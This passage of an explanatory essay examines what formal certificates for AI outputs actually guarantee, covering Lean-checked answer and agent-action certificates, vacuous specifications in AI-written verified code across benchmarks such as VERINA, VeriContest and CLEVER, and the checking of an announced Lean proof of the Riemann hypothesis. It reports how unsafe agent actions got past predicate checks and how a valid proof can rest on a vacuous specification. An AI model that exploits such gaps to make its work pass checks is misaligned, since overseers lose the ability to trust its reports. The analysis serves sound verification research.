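Supported claims carry 6 of the 8 units of weight (75%), and the contradicted claim carries 19%. If the code requires at least 50% support and allows at most 5% contradicted or contested weight, it blocks the answer.

Lean proves that whenever the code releases an answer, the contradicted and contested weight is within the limit. This follows from the release rule. But suppose the model misreads the allergy record and scores the allergy claim 0.90 for support and 0.05 for contradiction. Supported weight rises to 94%, contradicted weight falls to zero, and the code still releases the answer with a valid certificate.

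Koomullil's Lean code explicitly declares two bridge assumptions as axioms, which are statements that a proof uses without proving them. The assumptions are that the model judges support and contradiction correctly and that it splits the answer into claims faithfully. Even if both hold, a supported claim can be false because the documents may be wrong. Koomullil gives the example of a system that retrieves propaganda and then repeats it in claims the documents support.

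### What the tests measured

Koomullil tested this method on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. The test used 203 unaltered answers and 264 with an injected contradiction. The method caught all 264 contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the unaltered answers.

These figures warrant caution. The 6.4% comes from a support threshold of 50%, the best of those Koomullil tried. At the originally registered threshold of 90%, the method wrongly blocked 22.7%. Koomullil also rewrote three of the six hypotheses between runs because the original versions had proved unworkable or false.

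The test also used only contradictions that language models can recognise. Three models voted on each altered answer, and 36 of the original 300 were rejected because they did not get a majority. GPT-5 was one of the three and also judged support and contradiction in the test itself. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about subtler contradictions.

A simpler rule, which blocks an answer whenever the model finds a strong contradiction, caught 97.7% and wrongly blocked 4.4%. Most of the performance seems to come from the model's judgements. When the model judged each passage separately instead of all of them together, the share of answers wrongly blocked rose from 6.4% to 35%, even though the Lean proof was equally valid in both versions.

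Another certificate concerns search systems, which represent texts as lists of numbers and look for similar lists. Rewording a text should change its numbers less than changing its meaning does. With one widely used model, this condition held for 30% of 209 short questions but for all 64 longer paragraphs. A certificate can record whether the condition holds for a particular text, but only measurements like these show how often to expect it to hold.

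The certificate for agents' actions works much like the test for old files. Before each action, software evaluates predicates about matters such as the file's owner, age and location, and blocks the action if one is false. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into an agent's work in an isolated file system:

| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| Deny-list of forbidden text patterns | 5 of 18 (28%) |
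| Lean-checked predicates | 12 of 18 (67%) |

The predicates fell well short of the 95% target, although they did much better than the deny-list. They blocked none of six harmless deletions and similar actions, but six cases are too few to show that wrongful blocks are rare.

All six unsafe actions that got through satisfied the predicates. Five were deletions in a series of six, and the rule allowed up to five, so the software blocked only the last. The other action moved a recently edited file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age.

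Koomullil argues that the five deletions broke no rule and that a fairer count is 12 of 13. That count reasonably measures how well the predicates handled the kinds of danger they were written for. But the deletions were on Koomullil's own list of unsafe actions, so 12 of 18, or 67%, better measures how closely p matched safety in this test. Eighteen hand-picked actions cannot give a reliable rate for real attacks.

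### Why "no axioms used" does not make a predicate adequate

Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on. Koomullil's patent paper explains why a consumer should look at this list. A producer can fill in for any missing proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts as a proof of anything, but the placeholder then shows up in the list.

Of the 46 Lean results and definitions that Koomullil audited, 17 depend on no axioms at all, including those about agents' actions. This rules out hidden mathematical assumptions in the proofs. It does not show that the predicates are adequate, because a predicate is a definition, and Lean doesn't list definitions as axioms. A developer could write:

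```
def Safe (action : String) : Prop := True

theorem all_safe (action : String) : Safe action := True.intro
```

The definition makes every action count as safe, including "delete everything", and the proof of the theorem uses no axioms. Koomullil also warns that the kernel can compute a property correctly even if it is the wrong one.

The number of axioms can therefore be a misleading way to compare two certificates. The certificate for answers lists two assumptions about language models as axioms and the one for actions lists none, but both need assumptions that connect the proof to the real world. For actions, these assumptions are in the definitions, such as the choice to treat a user's old files as safe to delete.

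### A consistency check that ignores part of its record

Koomullil proposes attaching a record called the Universal Assurance Card to each answer. It contains the results of various checks and an overall verdict, such as "certified". A predicate called VerdictConsistent tests whether the verdict fits the other fields. For the verdict "certified", it requires that:

- the list of unverified layers is empty;
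- the check for forbidden content or actions succeeded;
- the preconditions for any action hold;
- contradicted claims have no weight;
- the request is within the system's declared scope.

VerdictConsistent ignores the weight of contested and unknown claims, the budget, the expiry date and several other fields. It also does not test the digital fingerprint that links the card to the underlying certificates. If a card meets the five conditions, VerdictConsistent returns true, even if the card has the verdict "certified" but also records 90% contested weight, an exceeded budget and an expiry date last week.

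Koomullil explains that the omissions are deliberate. The underlying certificate should block an answer with so much contested weight, and each organisation should apply its own acceptance policy to the card. This division of work is sensible if the policy covers what the consistency check leaves out. Koomullil's policy sketch limits contested weight and age but has no entry for the budget. In May 2026 the card was still a design and not part of the compiled Lean code.

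### Proof-Carrying Agent Actions: a bundle of records

"Proof" can also mean documentary evidence, as in "proof of delivery". *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses it in roughly this sense. Wang wants a common record for agents that run on different systems, since the same action can look different on each. Publishing data, for example, may appear as a typed command on one system and as a step in a hosted service on another.

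The software evaluates a proposed action, opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the decision, waits for human approval if the policy requires it, and records the outcome. The certificate contains a description of the action, receipts from the system that ran it, any approvals, material for replaying the decision, and references that help reveal tampering. During a replay, software recomputes the decision's risk result and checks for missing evidence, altered records or a changed policy.

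Suppose an employee mistakenly approves publishing a customer list. The certificate can identify who approved it, where the list went and which policy applied, and every check can pass, but the certificate does not prove that publication was harmless. The cryptographic certificates proposed for agents' actions do prove a mathematical statement, but only that some data satisfy the encoded policy.

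Wang tested the system on 24 sample situations, each replayed on four kinds of system, for a total of 96 cases. The tested system chose the expected response, such as allowing an action or asking for approval, in every case, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58% of them. Wang withheld the individual cases, so readers cannot judge how difficult they were.

Receipts were much less complete. They scored 0.516, where 1 means every expected receipt is present, because some of the systems report actions only afterwards. When Wang removed the integrity references, the system's accuracy stayed the same, but the records no longer had stable fingerprints. An intact record is useful in an investigation, but the decision it records may still be a bad one.

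### StatClaim: theorems about a declared study

*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a system that does prove theorems about outcomes, though only within a model. The system is a language for describing a study's statistical design, and it uses Lean to prove properties of the design before anyone collects data.

Suppose a trial gives one treatment to 50 people and another to 50 others, then compares their success rates using Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. The claim is that if the treatments work equally well, the test will wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time. In symbols:

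P_θ(R) ≤ 0.05 for every θ from 0 to 1

Here θ is the success rate that both treatments share, R is the set of results for which the test reports a difference, and P_θ(R) is the probability of getting a result in R. The proof covers every possible θ, so running the test on one set of data could not replace the proof.

StatClaim treats a calculation on actual data as a separate claim. If a researcher enters the observed counts, Lean can confirm that the program calculated the right p-value for them. Manathunga points out that this does not prove that the program will be right every time, or that the counts came from the declared sampling method.

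The 5% guarantee assumes, among other things, that the researchers fixed the group sizes before seeing any outcomes. Suppose they declare 50 people per group but look at the results every week and stop as soon as they see a significant difference. Each look is another opportunity for a false finding, so the error rate may exceed 5%. The theorem still holds for the declared study, but the researchers ran a different one. If they instead declare that stopping depends on the data but don't give a rule, StatClaim leaves the claim unresolved.

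Manathunga also used StatClaim to check 102 published designs for early-stage treatment trials. In one of them, researchers treat 9 patients and stop if nobody responds. Otherwise, they treat 15 more and conclude that the treatment is promising if more than 2 of the 24 respond. If the true response rate is 5%, they will reach this conclusion 9.3% of the time, within the 10% limit. If it is 25%, they will do so 90.3% of the time, just above the required 90%. Lean proved the error and power bounds for all 102 designs, but Manathunga checked only by numerical search that the designs are the best of their kind.

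A published analysis plan for a trial in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was harder to encode. One hypothesis in the plan uses a limit of −0.1 for a symptom score, which is appropriate only if higher scores are better. Neither the plan nor the trial protocol states this. If higher scores mean worse symptoms, the hypothesis is in the wrong direction. StatClaim's report lists the direction of the score as an assumption.

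### What a list of assumptions is worth

Koomullil defends conditional certificates on the grounds that their conditions are "named, machine-auditable, and rejectable, rather than buried inside an opaque confidence score". This is an advantage, because if a model reports 87% confidence in an answer, the consumer cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the source, its interpretation or the arithmetic. By contrast, a doctor who knows the symptom score in the lung-disease trial can settle one specific question. The log from the file-system test showed that the rule for moving files lacked an age condition, so a developer would know to add one.

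Koomullil also specifies what evidence an organisation should keep for each assumption about a model's judgement. For judgements of support and contradiction, the organisation should compare the model with human experts on documents from the same field and repeat the comparison monthly and whenever the model or the documents change.

A clearly stated assumption can still be false, and a list of assumptions may omit those built into definitions. A confidence score can also be informative if someone has compared it with results in similar cases. If 87 of every 100 answers with a score of 87% turn out to be right, the score is direct evidence about P, unlike a certificate with untested assumptions.

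A consumer can use a certificate together with measurements. The certificate rules out certain errors in the calculation and identifies assumptions to test, and the measurements show how often those assumptions hold. For the citation checker, someone would have to measure how often exact quotations support their claims separately for each model, since the figure was 79% for GPT-5 mini and 38% for Claude Opus 5.

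## Whether the specification says what was asked

A wrong program can have a valid proof if its specification permits wrong outputs, so a consumer also needs a way to judge the specification.

### Too weak, too strong, vacuous or wrong

A specification amounts to a set of permitted pairs, each made up of an input and an output. For the largest-number task, the set contains the pair ([5, 3, 7], 7) but not ([5, 3, 7], 3). The person who asked for the program also has a set of acceptable pairs in mind, at least roughly. The two sets can differ in several ways:

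- The specification is too weak if it permits a pair that the person would reject.
- It is vacuous if it is so weak that a program can satisfy it with wrong outputs, without even attempting the task.
- It is too strong if it rules out a pair that the person would accept. At worst it leaves no permitted output for some input, and then no program can satisfy it.
- It is wrong if it permits bad pairs and also rules out good ones.

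| Postcondition | Outputs it permits for [5, 3, 7] | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| the result is in the list, and no element exceeds it | 7 | none |
| the result is in the list | 3, 5 and 7 | too weak |
| no element exceeds the result | 7 and every larger number | too weak |
| true | every number | vacuous |
| the result is in the list and is greater than every element | none | too strong |
| the result is in the list and exceeds no element | 3 | wrong |

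Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition is "the result is at least 0". This postcondition is too weak, because a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. That program gives the wrong answer for [5, 3, 7], but the proof that it meets the postcondition is valid. If the list may contain negative numbers, the postcondition is also wrong, since it rules out the correct answer, −1, for [−3, −1, −7].

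Adding a precondition, by contrast, weakens a specification, because the specification places no limit on the output when the input violates the precondition. Requiring both n ≥ 1 and n < 1 would exclude every list, so every program would meet the specification. Dropping the requirement n ≥ 1 would make the specification too strong to meet, because no number is in an empty list.

Weak specifications also occur in serious systems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers verified in Dafny. IronFleet carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When other researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the faulty program still passed verification.

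### Three things that "verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate for AI-written code combines three separate measures:

1. Verifier acceptance: Dafny accepts the program and its proof.
2. Reference to the specification: at least one of the program's postconditions names a predicate or function from a separate specification file.
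3. Fidelity to the request: the specification captures what the user asked for.

A method passes the test for the second measure if at least one of its postconditions contains the name of a predicate or function that the specification file defines. The test takes less than 10 milliseconds and ignores what the predicate or function means.

Vempaty and colleagues use two versions of the largest-number program to separate the measures. In one, the specification file correctly defines a predicate called MaxCorrect, but the method has no postcondition. Dafny therefore never has to prove anything about the result, and it accepts the method whatever number it returns. In the other version, the method does refer to MaxCorrect, but the predicate only requires a non-negative result. In Dafny, it could look like this:

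```
predicate MaxCorrect(v: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(v: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(v, m)
{ m := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts this method, and its postcondition refers to the specification, but it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7].

To see how far the measures differ in practice, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025. In this pipeline, a language model writes a program in Dafny, and other software verifies it and translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and took ten samples for each problem in three sets of programming exercises:

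| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples that refer to a specification predicate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. Dafny still had to prove some things about them, such as that the programs finish. But the expected results were in test statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

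On HumanEval, 92.6% of all sampled programs passed the basic tests and 77.4% passed a more demanding set. Samples with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval. Vempaty and colleagues warn that the problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so this does not show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

Vempaty and colleagues also give two caveats about the low reference rates. First, Li and colleagues did not design their pipeline to write postconditions, and the model followed a prompt example that has none. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the use of acceptance as a summary, not the pipeline. Second, a specification without a reference can still be meaningful. A method that doubles x might have the postcondition r = 2x, which describes the result completely but fails the test because it names no predicate.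 A postcondition that names a predicate defined as "true" would pass. The 94.7% without a postcondition is therefore more informative than the 1.9% with a reference, which partly reflects a convention about where to write things.

Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, enforces that convention. It rejects any component whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. They tested it on two sets of Rust problems, counting a sample as verified only if every component had a proof:

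| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Verified samples | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified samples that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A specification that doesn't match the request could explain these failures, but so could a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests. Vempaty and colleagues do not estimate how many failures each of these caused.

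On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 samples were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification. Some of the other 781 specifications may be acceptable, since one check rejects any precondition that is not equivalent to a reference. The hidden tests still seem to have missed most of the faulty specifications, because they test only the program. A correct program can easily satisfy a specification that many wrong programs would also satisfy.

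### Testing a specification on good and bad outputs

A specification is a set of input-output pairs, so people can test it by checking whether particular pairs belong to it. It is too strong if it rejects an output known to be right, and too weak if it accepts one known to be wrong.

*VERINA*, by Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), is an early benchmark for AI-written specifications. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description, a reference program, a reference specification and tests. To score a model's specification, software first tries to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. If that fails, it uses the tests instead.

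One task is to remove the element at position k, counting from 0, from a list of length n. The correct precondition is k < n. If a model writes k < n − 1 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], it rules out k = 4, the last element. If it writes k < n + 1, it allows k = 5, where there is no element. One test is enough to expose each mistake. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that passed the tests for 52.3% of the tasks.

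Scores have since risen, but they depend heavily on the tests. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 scored 68.78% with VERINA's original tests and 44.44% with about 83 times as many tests. To find difficult wrong outputs, they had several models write specifications, then asked a more capable model for wrong programs that these specifications would accept. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114. Even the larger set of tests cannot show that the specifications that pass are right.

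*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to check its own reference specifications. It has 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications and proofs for the Verus verifier. A tool called Post2Exe turns a postcondition into an ordinary program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. A typical problem has about 2,600 wrong outputs, and most wrong outputs come from deliberately damaged versions of the correct program.

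Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions, and experts reviewed the rest by hand. The tests revealed 60 postconditions that were too weak, although people had already reviewed them. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8].

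When Xie and colleagues asked ten models to write the specifications themselves, the best, GPT-5.5, succeeded on 57.16% of them, though it wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.43% of the problems but succeeded on only 27.24% of the specifications.

At that time, proofs were an even bigger obstacle. Given a correct program and specification, GPT-5.5 wrote a valid proof in one attempt for only 13.82% of the problems. That obstacle has largely disappeared. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark, in about 35 hours and for $1,792. The comparison is not exact, because Opus 5.5 wrote its proofs in Lean and could revise them after seeing errors. Newer models would probably also write better specifications,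 but if some program satisfies a faulty specification, a producer can now get a proof for it almost as easily as for a good one.

Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every specification in a different form before translating it into Lean. They tested 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications against the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs, and reviewed the others individually or by sampling. They found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. This is good evidence that the restated specifications match the originals, but if an original misrepresents the problem, a faithful restatement will too.

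These benchmarks use some terms in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it permits only correct programs, whereas Xie and colleagues call that property "completeness".

### Certificates of strength and weakness

Tests can reveal that a specification permits unwanted outputs, but they cannot prove that it permits none. DafnyCert, a tool by Silva and colleagues, can prove that a specification permits only one output for each input. They call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it permits more than one for some valid input.

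A certificate of strength is a proof that any two outputs the specification permits for the same input are equal. For the largest-number task, the earlier argument that m₁ ≤ m₂ and m₂ ≤ m₁ is such a proof. DafnyCert generates a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification alone determines the answer.

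A certificate of weakness consists of a second program and an input. Dafny verifies that the second program meets the same specification as the original, and running it on the input shows that its output differs from the original's. DafnyCert finds such programs by making small changes to the original or replacing its whole body with a default value.

In one example, a method should return the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its postcondition only requires the result to be non-negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A second program always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it too. The specification came from a benchmark, where it was labelled strong.

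Silva and colleagues produced certificates for 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, 3,570 of them automatically. They certified 587 specifications as strong and 3,323 as weak. One benchmark deliberately asked a language model for a weak specification of each problem, so these counts don't show how common weak specifications are. The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' labels. Human annotators had labelled 218 of the methods, and the certificates contradicted 20 of those labels. In 19 of the 20 cases, the annotators had judged a weak specification to be strong.

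A specification can be strong, in the sense that it permits exactly one answer, and still be the wrong one. For example, a postcondition that describes the smallest number in a list would receive a certificate of strength even if the task was to find the largest. Silva and colleagues found a real specification that determined a single result, but not the one in the task description.

A weak specification can also be exactly right. Suppose the request is for the position of a largest number in the list [7, 3, 7]. Positions 0 and 2 are both correct, so a good specification should permit both. A certificate of weakness shows that the specification permits more than one answer, and a person has to decide whether that is acceptable. The certificate makes the decision easier by supplying a specific case to judge, such as adding no rungs to the ladder.

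### The argument from informal requests

All these methods compare a specification with something formal, such as a reference specification, a list of outputs or another program. The original request is usually a few sentences of ordinary language, and as Pollack points out, no machine can compare a formula with something informal. Translating the request into a formula does not help, because the translation is itself a specification that someone would have to check against the request. Checking it formally would require another translation, so no series of formal checks can establish that a specification matches the original request.

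*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) applies this point to proofs written by AI. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, somebody must decide whether "works" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that no part of the program waits forever, or that memory stays intact. That person must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory.

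Sometimes a request has no single correct translation into a specification. "Return the largest number in the list" does not settle what should happen if the list is empty. One programmer might require a non-empty list, and another might return a special value. Both specifications are reasonable, but they are not equivalent.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports this problem and a more ordinary one in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems. Each problem has a short English description and a human-written Lean specification. A model passes the specification task only if it proves that its specification is equivalent to the human one. Sosso and colleagues gave the problems to three AI agents and examined every disagreement.

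Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were faulty, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 13 more cases, the human specification was sound, but the English description also allowed a different reading. Over several attempts, the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 159 problems, but only 67 matched the human ones. The figure of 159 relies on the agent's own judgement of validity, although the researchers inspected its reasoning.

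In 15 of the faulty specifications, the writer wrote "P and Q" where the meaning required "if P, then Q". For the largest-number task, the correct condition is that for every j, if j < n, then v[j] ≤ m. If someone writes "j < n and v[j] ≤ m" instead, the condition requires every whole number j to be less than n. No list is long enough for that to be true, so no program can satisfy the condition. Lean still accepts the definition because it follows the rules of the language.

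Proving programs correct exposed only about half of these faults. On 34 problems with a faulty specification, the Claude agent wrote a program and proved that the program met the specification. The agents found many more faults by comparing specifications with each other and with the English description.

Because requests are informal, no formal proof can show that a specification matches what someone asked for, but there are several ways to get good evidence.

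### Ways to gather evidence

One way to check a specification is to have two people or models write it independently. A machine can then check whether the two versions are equivalent, and a difference points to a mistake or an ambiguity. The CLEVER audit suggests that this works well. Sosso and colleagues based their verdicts on the work of the Claude agent, which found faults in 81 entries, including one with a faulty supporting definition. The two agents that used other models independently found a fault in 77 of those 81.

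Agreement between two specifications is less informative than disagreement, because their writers can make the same mistake. A few of the agents' specifications matched faulty human ones for this reason. CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. This leaves a loophole, because any two specifications that no program can meet count as equivalent, however different they are.

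The program itself can serve as another independent version of the request. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes an AI prover, Aristotle, trying to prove that each of VERINA's 189 reference programs meets its reference specification. It proved 160 of these statements and showed that 23 were false. In one task, the program must return the k most frequent numbers in a list, and the postcondition required tied numbers to appear in the order they first occur. For [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and k = 2, the reference program's answer broke the postcondition. Harmonic attributes this to the way the postcondition handles ties, though a false statement alone does not show whether the program or the specification is wrong. *WybeCoder* (2026) settles this for 12 of VERINA's specifications by proving that no program can satisfy any of them.

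Examples also provide evidence, and people can judge them more easily than formulas. Somebody who cannot read Lean can still say that 7 is the right answer for [5, 3, 7] and 0 is not. Language models can suggest the cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 produced varied tests from plain-language requirements, and that these were very effective at detecting faulty specifications written by people. But the model may misread the request in the same way as the person who wrote the specification, so whoever made the request should confirm at least the unusual cases. The drop in GPT-5.5's score when Bai and colleagues added tests also shows how much a small set of examples can miss.

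A person can also read the specification, which is usually shorter than the code. In VERINA, the median length is 4 lines for the specification and 9 for the code. In VeriContest, the medians are 26 lines for the specification, 33 for the code and 94 for the proof, which the reader can skip.

Human review has a mixed record, however. At least two authors inspected every VERINA task, and Aristotle still found 23 mismatches. Xie and colleagues' reviewers missed 60 weak postconditions, and about half of CLEVER's specifications were faulty. Mistakes in short formulas can be hard to spot, especially a missing case or a misplaced "and". Review probably works better after the tests and comparisons have turned up specific cases to consider.

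Specifications can also be simpler than the code, because they can describe a result without saying how to find it efficiently. Harmonic uses the example of finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, where a subsequence is what remains after deleting some elements. For [3, 1, 2, 5], the answer is 3, from 1, 2, 5. VERINA's postcondition takes every subsequence, keeps those that increase, and requires the result to be the greatest of their lengths. A program that worked this way would be too slow for long lists, since each extra element doubles the number of subsequences. But the description is easy to compare with the request, and a proof can then show that a faster, less obvious algorithm satisfies it.

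Not every task has such a simple description. One VeriContest problem asks for the digits of a number in reverse, and Serbanuta and colleagues' specification builds the answer digit by digit, much as the program does. The specification works with numbers of any size and then checks whether the result fits within the computer's limits, so the proof still rules out some arithmetic errors. But if the same person or model wrote both the program and the specification and misunderstood the request, both could contain the same mistake, and the proof would still go through.

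When a request is ambiguous, the most direct remedy is to ask what was meant. Sosso and colleagues suggest that a language model should list the possible readings of a description and narrow them to one before scoring a specification. The person who made the request can settle some of these ambiguities better than any model, for instance by deciding what the program should return for an empty list.

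## Theorems, where the statement can be compared with the claim

Mathematics is the most favourable case for certificates because its claims are already nearly formal, so a reader can often compare a formal theorem with the original conjecture clause by clause.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ. For a real number s above 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this matters because it gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a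 given size can stray from its expected value.

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. It is a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with a four-page note but no paper setting out the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The library also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function.

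An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, outlines the argument. The first step, where most of the difficulty lies, uses number theory to set an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. The limit holds throughout long stretches of numbers that can start as far out as one likes. The second step uses analysis to show that a zero with real part above ½ would make those sums exceed the limit. Finally, a symmetry of ζ pairs any non-trivial zero with real part above ½ with one whose real part is below ½, so ruling out the first kind also rules out the second.

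Readers can see what the library proves without following this route. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the files, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 are the proof.

### The four checks

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one generated by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? By 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, had answered all four. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

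**The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It says that for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is ½. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the second condition excludes exactly the trivial zeros. The third is there because ζ normally has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one.

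A proof can rule out some mistakes in a statement. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because a, b and c can all be 0. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it will compile. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because a proof of it can compile. Suppose someone stated the Riemann hypothesis with the added condition that the imaginary part of s is between −1,000 and 1,000. A proof would compile, but it would establish only what mathematicians settled by computation long ago.

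Alpöge's release supplied the statements about Dirichlet L-functions, so they needed a fresh reading. Two of the three cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the clauses one by one and shows that "strictly" is essential. Some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, and a statement that included those zeros would be false.

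**Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on an earlier Anthropic project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also recommends isolating the code while compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

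A library could give the name "zeta" to some other function and prove a theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then compared these statements with what Alpöge's library proves. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche confirmed all five theorems, two about ζ and three about L-functions.

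Lean's kernel had a soundness bug that its developers described in August 2026, so acceptance by that kernel alone would have left some doubt. Several independent checkers therefore examined the exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes. The export cannot run code, so malicious instructions in the library could not have interfered with the checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is consistent.

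A few checkers neither accepted nor rejected the proof at first. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process it because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. lean4lean could not finish five files until Sutherland raised its step limit. These failures are evidence that the checkers were incomplete, not that the proof contains a false step. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large machine.

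Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose model helped find the proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them, because Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands. Using this agent would be a serious weakness if readers had to rely on Sutherland's report.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its theorem statements are identical to the originals and that all six kernels used in the test accepted it. The rewrite only had to prove the same short statements, so nobody had to compare its 76,000 lines with the original 17 million.

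### Nielsen's objection

J. L. Nielsen, of the Center for Topological Physics in Kansas, argued in a manuscript dated 20 November that the library does not contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As Schiller reports it, the argument runs as follows:

1. The proof passes through a predicate called anyGeometry, whose name suggests a geometric condition. The library defines it as true of everything. A more demanding predicate, geoOf, plays no part in the proof.
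2. The geometric object that the proof relies on is degenerate. For example, the numbers that should describe its shape are all zero.
3. Certain equalities hold by definition, because the library defines one side as a copy of the other.
4. The two sides of the final comparison are therefore the same object.
5. A kernel that accepts such a proof has only checked how its parts fit together, not whether the argument holds.

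Nielsen concluded that the library "certifies only the tautology" that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller tested the point about anyGeometry on the compiled library, which took 52 hours to build. A program collected every definition, theorem and axiom that the theorem's proof refers to, directly or indirectly. These are called constants in Lean, and there were 1,478,219 of them. They included anyGeometry but not geoOf, so Nielsen had described this part of the code correctly.

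The library passes the proof that anyGeometry holds from step to step, bundled with a second fact, about lattices. Schiller looked for a step that eliminates the geometric part, meaning one that extracts information from it, and found none. Two steps take it out of one bundle, but both put it straight into another. Later steps do use the fact about lattices.

The search could have missed some uses. In a trial on a small invented library, Schiller's program found four deliberate uses but missed a fifth, in which a proof of P was supplied to a theorem of the form "if P, then Q". Schiller also did not test whether the library would still compile without the geometric part. But a use of anyGeometry would not have been a flaw, because a condition that is true of everything implies nothing new.

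### Trivial steps and trivial statements

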